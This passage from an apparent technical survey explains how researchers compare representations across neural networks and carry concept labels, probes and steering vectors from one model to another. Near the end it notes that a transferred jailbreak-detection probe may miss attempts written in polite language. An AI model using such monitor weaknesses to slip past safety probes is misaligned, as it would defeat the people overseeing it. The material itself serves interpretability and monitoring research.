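Suppose two layers each represent ten uncorrelated concepts of equal variance. If they share eight of the ten, their linear CKA is 0.8. Two layers that share all ten can also score 0.8, if one concept has 4.3 times as much variance in one layer as in the other. The score does not distinguish these cases or, in the first case, show which eight concepts match. To find out, a researcher has to split each layer into concepts and compare those.

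### Extracting concepts and matching them

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, do this for image classifiers, one object class at a time. They take the photographs that a model assigns to a class such as "barbell", cut them into patches, and record the activations of each patch at one layer. They then factorise the resulting matrix A as

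A ≈ UW

where W has ten rows and U has no negative entries. Each row of W is a concept, in the form of a direction in activation space. The matching column of U gives the strength of that concept in every patch, and the patches with the highest strengths suggest a name for it.

To check whether a second model has the concept, they fit a linear regression that predicts these strengths from the second model's neurons, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. The similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. A high score means that a linear probe can read the concept from the second model, though factorising that model's own activations might not produce the same concept.

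Kondapaneni and colleagues tested the method on two models with a known difference. They trained both on bird photographs and added a small pink square to some of them. For one model, the square appeared on 70 percent of the pictures of a single species, so it was a useful clue. For the other, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help identify any of them. Both models reached about 34 percent accuracy. One of the first model's concepts responded to the square, and that concept's similarity score with the second model was about zero, while two of the first model's other concepts had high scores. In the *ReSi* tests, CKA also separated image models that differed in their use of a planted clue, but it could not have shown what the clue was.

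They then compared four pairs of ordinary models at the layer before the output: two residual networks of different depths, two vision transformers of different sizes, a residual network and a transformer, and two transformers with different self-supervised training. Most concepts scored above 0.6. That is a lenient standard, since a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36 percent of the variance in a concept's strength. The scores also form a continuum, so the share of concepts that two models have in common depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

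In three of the four pairs, some concepts had low or medium similarity but mattered to the model's classifications. One concept in the residual network ResNet-50 responded to hands lifting a barbell. The regression from a small vision transformer overestimated this concept's strength on pictures of weight plates and underestimated it on pictures of people near gym equipment, so the transformer apparently has no feature for the action itself. To see whether such gaps affect behaviour, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one concept's real strengths with the regression's predictions, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the classifier. The outputs changed more for concepts with lower similarity, but only if the concept was important to the classification.

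They also warn against judging a match by the patches that activate a concept most strongly. Regression penalises large errors heavily, so it fits the strongest examples first. The actual and predicted concepts can therefore share their top patches but be uncorrelated on all the others. People usually name concepts from these top examples, so they could give two concepts the same label even if the concepts behave differently on most inputs.

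### Concepts as clusters of inputs

A factorisation represents each concept as a straight direction. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scalars*, instead define a concept as a region, possibly curved, where activations lie close together. They compared four vision transformers and found some concepts common to all of them. They also report that models trained with more supervision tended to organise images less by meaning.

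Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, apply the same method to language models with up to 32 billion parameters. It has four steps:

1. Record one layer's activations for 100,000 tokens, drawn from 5,000 Wikipedia sentences.
2. Compress them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep near neighbours together.
3. Find dense clusters of at least 50 tokens, and give each token a degree of membership in each cluster. Each cluster counts as a concept.
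4. For every pair of tokens i and j, compute how similar their memberships are, s = 1 − ½Σ|pᵢ − pⱼ|, where the sum runs over the clusters. The alignment score of two layers is 1 minus the average absolute difference between their values of s.

The last step compares relations between tokens, so the clusters of one layer need not correspond one to one with those of another. Specht and colleagues checked the score on layers within a model, where a layer's closest match should be one of its immediate neighbours. This was true for 97.8 percent of layers with linear CKA and 99.7 percent with the cluster score. Neighbours also stood out more with the cluster score, at 2.5 standard deviations above a layer's average score, compared with 1.3 for linear CKA. In Qwen3-8B, linear CKA was so uniformly high from about layer 6 to layer 36 that it showed no detail there.

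Between models, the results depended on family. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters had high scores with one another in a broad band along the diagonal. Scores between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were much lower, with only a faint diagonal and block in the middle layers. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found debiased CKA above 0.7 for most pairs of language models, including pairs from different families.

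Both results can be true because CKA mostly reflects the directions with the most variance, whereas small clusters depend on directions with less. Suppose that a layer in each of two models has three directions with a variance of 9 each, which separate tokens into broad kinds, and twenty with a variance of 1 each, which separate finer concepts within each kind. If the layers share only the three broad directions, their CKA is 243/263, or 0.92, although 43 percent of each layer's variance has no counterpart in the other. Such a score can miss structure like a cluster of 50 tokens out of 100,000.

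The difference could have other causes. Hu and colleagues built their inputs around single words, while Specht and colleagues used tokens from running text. The Qwen3 models also share a tokenizer, but Llama uses a different one. Specht and colleagues therefore had to average the memberships of shorter tokens to match longer ones, which could by itself lower the score between families, especially as about half of the concepts in both models were syntactic. Wolfram and Schein found that models from different families agree on many nearest neighbours, so their fine structure can't be entirely different. A direct test would compute CKA and the cluster score on the same tokens for several pairs of families. Specht and colleagues compared the two measures only between layers of one model.

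The cluster score is also hard to interpret on its own. In the median layer, only 45 percent of tokens belonged to any cluster. Two tokens outside all clusters have identical memberships (all zero), so the formula treats them as perfectly similar. If every token belonged fully to one of many small clusters or to none, two unrelated clusterings that each covered 45 percent of the tokens would score about 0.63, and two clusterings that matched only in which tokens they left out would score close to 1. The contrast between the Qwen pairs and the Llama pair is therefore more informative than any single score.

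Another experiment by Specht and colleagues shows how much a baseline matters. They measured how far English sentences and their Mandarin translations activate the same clusters within one model. In Qwen3-8B, the overlap was 24.4 percent for true translations and 20.1 percent for random pairs of sentences. In GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English text, the figures were 14.1 and 14.0 percent.

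Specht and colleagues also matched individual clusters between two successive versions of Tulu-3-8B, a model made by training Llama-3.1-8B further in several rounds and released after each one. They paired the clusters one to one, left out those without a good partner, and had a language model label the clusters. At layer 14 the matched labels mostly made sense. At layer 15 more clusters stayed unmatched, and one of the best-scoring pairs joined "Name beginnings" to "Equality symbols". The overall score between these versions stayed above 0.8 at every layer, so even closely related models with a high score can have individual concepts that do not correspond.

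### Subtracting what two inputs have in common

A researcher can choose inputs that isolate one concept instead of extracting every concept from a layer. Gao (2026), in *Contrastive-Difference CKA Reveals Concept-Specific Structural Alignment Across Language Model Architectures*, uses pairs of contrasting inputs, such as code and ordinary language, or a reasoning task and a recall task. In each model, Gao subtracts the activations for one input of a pair from those for the other, which cancels out anything the two inputs have in common. The differences form a table with one row per pair, and CKA compares the two models' tables.

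Gao tested six concepts across several model families. For five of them, the differences were significantly more alike than general similarity between the models would explain (p ≤ 0.017), which standard CKA could not detect. The result for the sixth, safety, was not significant (p = 0.08). The agreement was only moderate, but functional transfer was nearly perfect, meaning that a concept stayed usable when carried from one model to another.

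Centring may partly explain this combination. CKA first subtracts each column's mean, and the mean of a table of differences is the average shift between inputs with the concept and inputs without it. If Gao's version centres in the usual way, it discards this average and compares only how the shift varies from pair to pair. A classifier that detects the concept can rely on the average alone. Two models could therefore each have a clean direction for "code", which makes transfer easy, while the variation around that direction has little in common. Taking differences between inputs also removes much of the signal but keeps the noise of both, which would lower CKA further.

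The work is a preprint by a single author, and some of the statistics are fragile. With six concepts, a strict correction for multiple tests would require p below 0.0083, so a value of 0.017 would fail. The suggestion that agreement grows with scale is based on one pair of models with 70 billion parameters each, and Gao says it needs replication. Gao doesn't claim that the score predicts how accurate a transfer will be, and suggests more modest uses, such as flagging unusual architectures. Gemma stood out as unusual, with an area under the curve of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

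### When features share neurons

Methods that compare neurons directly can give a low score to models with identical features. The reason is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features. This works if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active for any one input. For example, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars causes little confusion if the two rarely appear together.

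Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show how mixing features within neurons affects soft matching, the optimal transport method that pairs neurons by correlation. Suppose one network has a separate neuron for each of several uncorrelated features, while each neuron in the other mixes n features equally. A mixed neuron then correlates with its best match at only 1/√n, or about 0.58 for three features. The score also falls if both networks mix features in pairs but the pairs differ. If one network combines features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other combines 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, matched neurons share one feature and correlate at 0.5.

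CKA ignores rotation, but superposition lowers it too. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider n uncorrelated features of equal variance, which each network compresses into m neurons with its own matrix, A or B. With many inputs, CKA becomes the cosine between AᵀA and BᵀB. If the entries of both matrices are independent random numbers, the networks are like two untrained random layers whose inputs vary along n directions, and the counting argument for such layers gives

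CKA ≈ m / (m + n)

Two layers of 100 neurons that encode the same 1,000 features would score 0.09. The score can even be higher for a pair with fewer features in common. By the same calculation, two layers of 400 neurons that each encode 1,000 features but share only half of them would score about 0.14. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

Compression need not lose information. If only k of the n features are active at a time, about k ln(n/k) neurons are enough to recover them all, up to a constant factor, by a result from compressed sensing. For 10 active features out of 1,000, k ln(n/k) is about 46. However, recovery is a weak standard for saying that two networks have the same features, because even two untrained random layers meet it if their inputs are sparse. The calculation also assumes that the two networks arrange their features independently. Liu and colleagues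 acknowledge that similar training may lead to similar arrangements, which would make the loss smaller.

A natural remedy is to disentangle the features before comparing them. Longon and colleagues tried this on small networks that had to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained two networks of each size from different random starts, then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each. They applied soft matching to the autoencoders' features instead of the neurons, which amounts to optimal transport between two dictionaries of concepts. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, approaching 1 for the largest. It fell for the networks with 8 neurons, perhaps because these had learned few features in common.

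The results on real networks were mixed. Longon and colleagues compared pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation. In a vision transformer, disentangling raised the soft matching score at both layers they tested. In ResNet-50, it raised the score at a late layer but lowered it at an intermediate one. They suggest that features in earlier layers are simpler and less entangled, so the autoencoder's errors there outweigh the benefit of disentangling.

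With linear regression, a sparse autoencoder's features generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the original neurons did. But predicting one autoencoder's features from the other's worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, except in the largest artificial networks. This is puzzling because it should have been the easiest prediction if both autoencoders had recovered the same true features. Longon and colleagues attribute this to the combined errors of two imperfect autoencoders, but they also accept that the autoencoders may partly construct new features instead of uncovering existing ones.

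Liu and colleagues report a similar gain between DINO and CLIP, two vision models trained in different ways. In most of the layers they tested, sparse features of one model predicted the other's activations better than raw activations did. But they trained the autoencoders jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's features. The better prediction is therefore partly a result of this training, so it is only limited evidence of superposition.

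### One dictionary for several models

Two sparse autoencoders trained separately can split the same activations into different features, even on identical data. Joint training avoids having to match the features afterwards. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues train on the activations of several vision models at once with one shared dictionary, so concept 40 is the same concept in every model by construction. A *crosscoder* is a related design that sums the encoded activations of all the models to form a common code.

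Concepts with the same number in two models do not necessarily have the same meaning. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things that researchers call concept alignment. Let x₁ and x₂ be two models' activations for the same input, E₁ and E₂ the encoders that turn activations into concept strengths, and D₁ and D₂ the decoders that turn concept strengths back into activations.

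- *Translation* holds if D₂(E₁(x₁)) ≈ x₂, so that encoding with one model and decoding with the other gives the right activations.
- *Concept consistency* holds if E₁(x₁) ≈ E₂(x₂), so that the same concepts are active to the same degree in both models.

Translation and consistency would imply each other if different codes always decoded to different activations. A dictionary with more concepts than neurons breaks this condition. Suppose the direction for "chess" is exactly the sum of the directions for "board game" and "competition". A code with only "chess" active and a code with the other two active then decode to identical activations. If one model used the first code and the other used the second, translation would be perfect, but a label carried from one model to the other would be wrong. Dhimoila and colleagues found that training for translation did not reliably produce consistency,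 or the reverse. A crosscoder's separate encoders generally achieved neither, because the method only works on their sum.

Dhimoila and colleagues also distinguish agreement on individual inputs from agreement over a population. For example, if concept 40 is active for 5 percent of inputs in each of two models, the models agree over the population, even if those inputs are entirely different. Population-level methods need no matched inputs, but on real activations they failed to recover matches between individual inputs. Adding matched inputs for 1 percent of the data fixed this.

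The table sorts this section's methods by these two distinctions. It places universal sparse autoencoders and crosscoders as Dhimoila and colleagues do, and extends their scheme to the other methods.

| Method | What has to agree | Level |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Raw representations | Individual inputs |
| Contrastive-difference CKA | Differences between raw representations | Individual pairs of inputs |
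| Regression onto extracted concepts | One model's concepts and the other's raw representation | Individual inputs |
| Cluster score | Concept memberships | Individual pairs of inputs |
| Soft matching of sparse autoencoder features | Concepts | Individual inputs |
| Universal sparse autoencoders | Raw representations, after translation | Individual inputs |
| Crosscoders | Concepts, through a common code | Individual inputs |
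| Sarkar's comparison of eigenvalue lists | Raw representations | Population |

Dhimoila and colleagues propose training on several of these objectives together. They report that the resulting autoencoder does at least as well as crosscoders and universal sparse autoencoders on the measures those methods are designed to improve. To check their alignment score against human judgement, they showed people the images that most strongly activate a concept in one model and asked which of two sets of images came from its counterpart in another. The odds of a correct answer were 2.75 times as high for well-aligned concepts as for concepts from autoencoders trained without alignment. If people were only guessing for the unaligned concepts, they would have been right about 73 percent of the time for the well-aligned ones, so even well-aligned concepts would often not look alike to people.

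### Looking for what differs

When two models are very similar, matching their concepts mostly finds the same concepts in both. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) shows this with two training stages of a small network that learned to recognise the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8, with accuracies of 94 and 98 percent. Factorising each stage's activations into concepts gave nearly identical top images for the two stages, because the stages differed on uncertain images that were not near the top for any concept.

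Their alternative looks directly for groups of inputs that are close together in one model and far apart in the other. For each input, it ranks all the others by distance in each model, then divides the difference between the two ranks by the smaller rank. An image that moves from 1st to 101st place therefore counts for much more than one that moves from 500th to 600th. Clustering the inputs by these scaled differences produces small sets of images that are close together in only one model. In the digit network, these sets contained images that the earlier stage grouped together and the later stage had learned to separate.

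Some of the differences may be superficial, for example if one model only stretches certain directions. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore offer an optional first step, which learns a matrix M that maximises the CKA between AM and B, where A and B are the two representations. Rotating A doesn't change CKA, so M can only raise it by stretching, shrinking or removing directions. Differences that remain after this step are less likely to be just a matter of scale. But CKA gives most weight to the largest directions, so correcting the small ones raises it very little, and some of the remaining differences may still be superficial.

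## Carrying concept labels from one model to another

Labelling a model's neurons or features with the concepts they respond to is slow and expensive. For each layer, a researcher typically trains a sparse autoencoder, has another language model describe every feature and checks the descriptions, then repeats the process for the next model. If two models share concepts, a map between them should let the researcher reuse the labels. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving at one to two orders of magnitude. Transfer is also a stricter test than a similarity score, because each label predicts which new inputs will activate a neuron, and that prediction can be wrong for some concepts even when it is right for others.

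The procedure has five steps:

1. Label neurons, features or directions in one model, the source.
2. Run the same unlabelled inputs through the source and the target model, and record one layer of each.
3. Fit a map between the two activation matrices.
4. Pass each label through the map to a neuron or direction in the target.
5. Check the label on the target, using inputs that played no part in the earlier steps.

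Steps 1 to 4 produce labels for any two models, related or not, so everything depends on step 5.

CKA can help with step 2, since a pair of layers with a high debiased score is a sensible place to fit a map. However, the labelled concept may lie in a direction with too little variance to affect the score. CKA cannot do step 4 because it returns only a score, and that step needs a map.

The map also has to run in the right direction, which depends on what it carries. Let x be the source's activations for an input and y the target's. A linear probe with weights w gives the score x·w. If M is a map that predicts the source from the target, so that x ≈ yM, then x·w ≈ y·(Mw), and the probe's label carries over to the target direction Mw. A *steering vector* v, which researchers add to a model's activations to make the output express a concept, needs a map T that predicts the target from the source,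 and it becomes vT. With a rotation, T is the transpose of M, so both calculations give the same target direction. With regression they generally don't, so a regression that carries probes well may carry steering vectors badly.

### Labels from a transport plan

A transport plan between neurons can carry labels without any further fitting. Suppose the source has two neurons, labelled "chess" and "dreams", the target has three, and optimal transport returns this plan:

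| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chess" | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| "dreams" | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Each target neuron gets the weighted average of the labels matched to it, with weights equal to its column divided by the column total. Target 1 gets only the chess label and target 3 only the dreams label. Target 2 gets half of each, which suggests that neither label is safe to use for it.

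Such a split can have several causes. Target 2 may respond to both topics. If the two source neurons are uncorrelated, an equal mixture of them correlates at about 0.71 with each. Target 2 may also respond to neither topic and receive mass from both neurons only because the fixed totals require it to be matched. Or it may be a second chess neuron that the source's single chess neuron has too little mass to cover, so the rest comes from "dreams". The correlations used to compute the plan distinguish these cases, but the plan alone does not. Partial matching could leave a poorly matched neuron unlabelled, which is often better.

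An undivided label can also be wrong. When both layers have the same number of neurons, the exact plan is one-to-one, so every target neuron gets a single label, even if it has no true counterpart. The Sinkhorn algorithm, by contrast, can split a label through smoothing alone. With the costs from the earlier two-against-three example and ε = 0.2, target 1 would be 93 percent chess and 7 percent dreams for this reason.

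This use of a transport plan is an illustration. Puri and colleagues did not include optimal transport among the maps they compared, and Cui and colleagues used transport plans to carry weights, not labels.

### Labels from text, for vision models

An earlier method for images takes its concept labels from text, so it needs no labelled neurons. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar representations. Any phrase therefore has a direction in CLIP's image space. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, ran the ImageNet photographs through CLIP and other vision models, then fitted a linear map plus a constant shift from each model's representations to CLIP's. They could then score another model's representation of any photograph against a phrase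 such as "red food". They kept the map simple because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the representations.

The transferred phrases worked well for many concepts. Self-supervised vision transformers, trained without class labels, sorted photographs into 17 broad categories with 85 percent accuracy. For a ResNet-50, scores for 28 attributes reached an AUROC of 0.8. AUROC is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so guessing would give 0.5. But on written digits, most models did barely better than chance.

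Moayeri and colleagues also translated directions into words. They took the weight vectors that three classifiers use to recognise the ImageNet classes, mapped them into CLIP's space and had a language model turn each vector into a single word. People judged the word relevant to the class's photographs in 92 to 95 percent of cases. This was a favourable test, because the map was fitted on photographs of the same classes.

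### A labelled atlas for language models

Language models have no ready-made equivalent of CLIP, so Puri and colleagues used a labelled sparse autoencoder as the common reference. Their "concept atlas" consists of about 16,000 features that an existing autoencoder extracts from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Each feature has an automatically generated description. The target models were GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fitted the maps on 500,000 short texts, using each neuron's maximum activation across the tokens in a text, and kept another 500,000 texts for testing.

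Each map is a table with one row per target neuron and one column per atlas feature. To look for a concept, the researcher builds a query by setting the relevant features to 1 and the rest to 0, then ranks the target's neurons by the cosine between their rows and the query. For the feature "Chess-related terminology and figures", the top neuron in one Llama layer responded to annotated chess moves, and the top neuron in another version of the model responded to a text about chess software. For a feature about dreams, the top neuron in one version of Llama responded to a passage on dreams. The top neurons in two other versions responded to related but different concepts, a hallucination caused by tiredness in one and drifting off to sleep on a plane in the other.

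Three tests measured how well the labels' underlying features carried over.

- *Ranking texts.* For 100 random atlas features, they checked whether the texts that activate the feature also come top when the target model ranks them by the translated direction. The score is average precision, which depends mainly on the top of the ranking.
- *Retrieval.* They chose 454 neurons in layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Llama that already had reliable descriptions. For each one, a language model wrote 20 texts from the description. These went through the atlas to form a query, and the query should lead back to the original neuron. The score is the average of 1/rank.
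- *Steering.* They added the translated directions for ten concepts to the target's activations and had GPT-4o mini judge whether the generated text expressed the concept. A score of 0 means no more often than without steering, and 100 means always.

The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned Llama. The first two scores are for layer 19, and the steering score is for five layers at once.

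| Map | What a neuron's row contains | Ranking texts | Retrieval | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Covariance with each feature | 0.23 | 0.16 | 36 |
| Correlation | Correlation with each feature | 0.23 | 0.25 | 48 |
| Linear regression | Weights that best predict the neuron from the features | 0.17 | 0.03 | 7 |
| Semantic Lens | Average feature activations on the texts that excite the neuron most | 0.18 | 0.80 | 23 |
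| Orthogonal Procrustes | The neuron's row in the best-fitting rotation | 0.49 | 0.97 | 85 |
| Guessing or a random direction | | 0.046 | 0.015 | 2 |

Procrustes came first on all three tests, though not always by as much. Its AUROC, which weighs the whole ranking equally, was 0.86 on the first test, compared with 0.82 for covariance. With steering at layer 12 alone, correlation (41) and covariance (40) did slightly better than Procrustes (37).

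The retrieval score of 0.97 comes from unusually easy cases. The 454 neurons tested, out of 14,336 in the layer, were selected because their descriptions were reliable and the texts written for each neuron activated it more than any other. The guessing baseline of 0.015 is what 454 candidates would give, so the correct neuron apparently had to be distinguished from only 453 others. If every neuron in the layer were a candidate, guessing would score about 0.0007, and the correct neuron would have to be distinguished from many more.

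The steering scores also have a weakness, because Puri and colleagues reported the best result from ten steering strengths, and the judge checked only for the concept, not for sensible prose. In one of their examples, steering towards "Reddit comments" made Llama repeat that it did not understand the joke. However, random directions tested the same way scored close to zero, so the concept itself did carry over. A more informative comparison is with steering vectors computed directly in Llama. Averaged over five layers, steered one at a time, those vectors scored 37.8, compared with 32.2 for vectors translated by Procrustes and 2.5 for random ones.

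The choice of Llama layer had a fairly small effect on average precision in the text-ranking test. Average precision was 0.44 at layer 25 of Llama's 32, which is at about the same relative depth as layer 20 of Gemma's 26. It was 0.49 at Llama's layer 19 and 0.43 at its layer 3.

### Why the rotation did best

Puri and colleagues did not test why Procrustes won, but the algebra suggests a reason. Suppose two target neurons have these covariances with two atlas features that often occur together:

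| | "chess" | "board games" |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 5 |

The two rows are nearly parallel, so a query for "chess" has a cosine of 0.78 with neuron 1 and 0.62 with neuron 2. The table is the sum of a strong pattern common to both neurons (singular value 9) and a weak one that separates them (singular value 1). The standard Procrustes solution sets every singular value to 1, which turns this table into the identity matrix. The same query then scores 1 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2.

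Procrustes therefore stops a few large shared directions from dominating the rest, as they do in CKA. It also forces the rows of any two target neurons to be at right angles, which helps in a retrieval test, where scores depend on telling neurons apart. Consistent with this, when Puri and colleagues converted the similarities to probabilities, Procrustes gave the correct neuron 0.92 on average, while Semantic Lens gave it only 0.05 despite often ranking it first. But if a layer contains two neurons that both respond to chess, the constraint exaggerates the difference between them.

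Regression got worse as it was fitted on more texts. Its retrieval score was 0.85 with 10,000 texts, level with Procrustes, then fell to 0.77 with 50,000, 0.21 with 100,000 and 0.03 with 500,000. This is unexpected, because ordinary overfitting should shrink as data grows. One possible explanation is that many atlas features are very rare. In a small sample they never activate and get no weight, while in a larger one they activate a few times and can get large, arbitrary weights. The regression had no penalty on large weights, and adding one would probably help.

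Procrustes also needs a fair amount of data. With 1,000 texts, its retrieval score was 0.36, and it did no better than covariance on the text-ranking test.

### Moving a probe without target labels

A linear probe attaches a label to a direction, and it can be moved between models in the same way. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) begins with a theorem that suggests why this might work. If two models have final layers of equal width with no redundant directions, and they give identical output scores for every input, then an invertible linear map connects their final-layer activations. The theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works, because real models do not give identical outputs and the theorem does not cover middle layers.

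They trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, for toxicity, jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), harmful content, sentiment, content moderation and six specific kinds of harm. They kept only the directions in activation space that at least one probe uses. They then aligned the target with these directions on about 21,000 different texts, using ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They used the target's labels only for the final evaluation. The table gives AUROC for the source, for Mistral-7B, and for a network with Qwen's architecture and random, untrained weights.

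| Concept | Qwen-7B (source) | Mistral-7B | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The sentiment labels carried over almost perfectly, but the jailbreaking labels lost most of their accuracy. For harmful content, the untrained network's accuracy above chance was nearly half of Mistral's, so much of that result doesn't depend on the target model having learned the concept.

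Lee and Kondor also trained a classifier on word counts alone, giving rare words more weight. With 500 labelled texts, it scored 0.836 on toxicity and 0.710 on sentiment. The transferred probes scored higher on both, but by only 0.09 on toxicity, which is often recognisable from single words. The source probes had probably learned from more than 500 labels, which would give the transferred probes some advantage in this comparison. A probe trained directly on 500 labelled Mistral examples scored 0.912 on toxicity and 0.975 on sentiment, about the same as the transferred probes.

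Procrustes did badly here. In transfer to a smaller Qwen model with the most data, it averaged 0.744 over the five main concepts, compared with 0.864 for ridge regression. This is the reverse of the atlas result, so no kind of map is best for every sort of label. In retrieval, a map has to distinguish hundreds of neurons. To move a probe, it only has to predict a few scores accurately, and stretching some directions more than others helps with that. The regression also had a penalty and far fewer quantities to predict.

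### Moving a steering vector

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, moved steering vectors for eleven concepts between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the differences in activations between paired texts with and without each concept. For seven concepts, the vector is the average of these differences, and for the other four it is their first principal direction. They fitted the map from the source model to the target model by ordinary least squares.

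The table shows how strongly the output expressed happiness or fear, as rated by GPT-4o mini from 0 to 10. The transferred columns give one score for each of the two possible source models.

| Concept and target | No steering | Target's own vector | Transferred, map fitted on the concept's own texts | Transferred, map fitted on another concept's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, Llama 2 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 9.2, 8.9 | 6.3, 5.7 |
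| Happiness, Qwen2 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.3, 7.7 | 3.9, 7.4 |
| Happiness, Llama 3.1 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 9.3, 7.7 | 6.7, 7.7 |
| Fear, Llama 2 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 8.8, 8.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |
| Fear, Qwen2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 7.2, 9.2 | 3.5, 3.4 |
| Fear, Llama 3.1 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 8.5, 8.4 | 7.1, 5.1 |

With a map fitted on the concept's own texts, the transferred vectors worked about as well as the target's own. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared way of representing concepts, but for the average-difference vectors the result is close to automatic. Let S and T be the source's and target's activations on the paired texts, and let the column c hold +1 for each text with the concept and −1 for each text without. Up to a constant, the two models' steering vectors are cᵀS and cᵀT. Least squares finds a map A with T = SA + R, where the error R is uncorrelated with everything a linear read-out of S can produce.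 If some linear read-out of S reproduces c on these texts, then cᵀR = 0 and

cᵀT = cᵀSA

The transferred vector is then exactly the target's own vector, whatever the two models have in common. If there are fewer texts than neurons, the condition holds for nearly any source model, even an untrained one. The published scores are consistent with this. For willingness to accept correction, Llama 2 gave the matching answer with a probability of 91.2 percent under its own vector and 91.4 percent under each transferred one. For sycophancy, the probability was 70.1 percent under its own vector and 70.0 and 70.2 percent under the transferred ones.

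Maps fitted on another concept's texts are therefore the real test, and their results are mixed. Happiness improved in all six cases, though sometimes only slightly. Fear barely changed, except from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. For the other seven concepts, excluding harmfulness and fairness, these maps raised the probability of the matching answer in 38 of 42 combinations of concept, source and target. When GPT-4o mini rated free-form answers, the score rose in only 26 of 42, compared with 34 for maps fitted on the concept's own texts.

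Two further controls show that a fitted map is necessary. Huang and colleagues added a source vector without a map, between the two Llama models of equal width, and separately used a random matrix as the map. In both cases the probabilities on two-choice questions drifted towards 50 percent. This drift can look like success when a concept starts well below 50 percent. The random matrix raised one concept in Llama 2 from 30 to 52 percent for this reason, while the fitted map reached 73 percent from the same source. A researcher who tests transfer on two-choice questions therefore needs some concepts that start above 50 percent.

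### How a transferred label goes wrong

*The source label is wrong.* An accurate map will then carry the wrong label to the other model, and no measure of the map's fit will reveal the error. Two of the three atlas tests used the features' activations and not their descriptions, so they would have given the same scores if every description had been false. Only the steering test relied on the descriptions. To detect this error, the researcher has to test the label on the source model before transferring it. Someone who has seen only the label writes new texts, some that fit it and some that do not, and the source feature should respond only to those that fit. The filter that left 454 Llama neurons worked roughly like this, and the small number suggests that many automatic descriptions would fail such a test.

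*Two concepts occur together in the shared inputs.* If every text about chess in the fitting data contains move notation, a map cannot separate a chess neuron from a notation neuron. The Llama neuron that responded to annotated moves could be either. Held-out texts from the same collection have the same problem. The control is a set of texts that separates the two concepts, such as an essay about a chess champion without any moves, and strings that look like notation but have nothing to do with chess.

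The jailbreaking probe shows how much a label can depend on the other probes in the set. Lee and Kondor removed it from their set of 11 and kept only the part of its direction that the other ten could express. This left only 17 percent of the direction (by squared length), yet the probe's AUROC on Mistral rose from 0.669 to 0.922. They attribute the result to correlations with toxicity and harmful content. A monitor built this way may work on their test data but miss a jailbreak attempt written in polite language.

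When the target model lacks the concept, every method still returns a best match. For the concept of dreams, that match may be neurons for sleep and hallucination. Training a linear probe directly on the target with some labelled examples can test for this. If that probe also fails, the target probably doesn't represent the concept in a linearly readable form at that layer. If it succeeds, the fault lies in the transfer.

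When Lee and Kondor fitted their map to a smaller Qwen model on film reviews alone, sentiment transferred at 0.966 but toxicity at only 0.596. A probe trained on 500 of the smaller model's own labelled examples scored 0.896, so the model does represent toxicity. The reviews contained too little toxic text for the map to learn that direction, and fitting it on a collection of chatbot conversations instead raised the score to 0.902. The failure on digits is harder to interpret. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that models trained on ImageNet do not represent what distinguishes one digit from another. But the map was also fitted on ImageNet photographs, which may contain too few digits to learn from, and CLIP itself performed poorly on the task. A probe trained on labelled digits would help decide between these explanations.

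*The map builds the concept itself.* A linear map from thousands of neurons has enough free parameters to assemble "toxic" from traces of individual words, even if the target never combines them into a concept. Leaving the concept out of the fitting texts is a risky control because the map can then miss a concept that the target does have, as the film reviews show. A better control is to repeat the whole procedure, with the same texts and the same kind of map, on an untrained copy of the target. Any score the copy reaches comes from the inputs and the map. The transferred label should also beat a classifier on word counts trained on the same labels as the source probe. For steering vectors, the equivalent precaution is to fit the map on texts that cover many topics but exclude the pairs that defined the vector.

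## Whether models with similar representations behave alike

A probe that transfers between two models shows that both contain some information, but a model can contain information without acting on it. Three claims about a pair of models need separate evidence:

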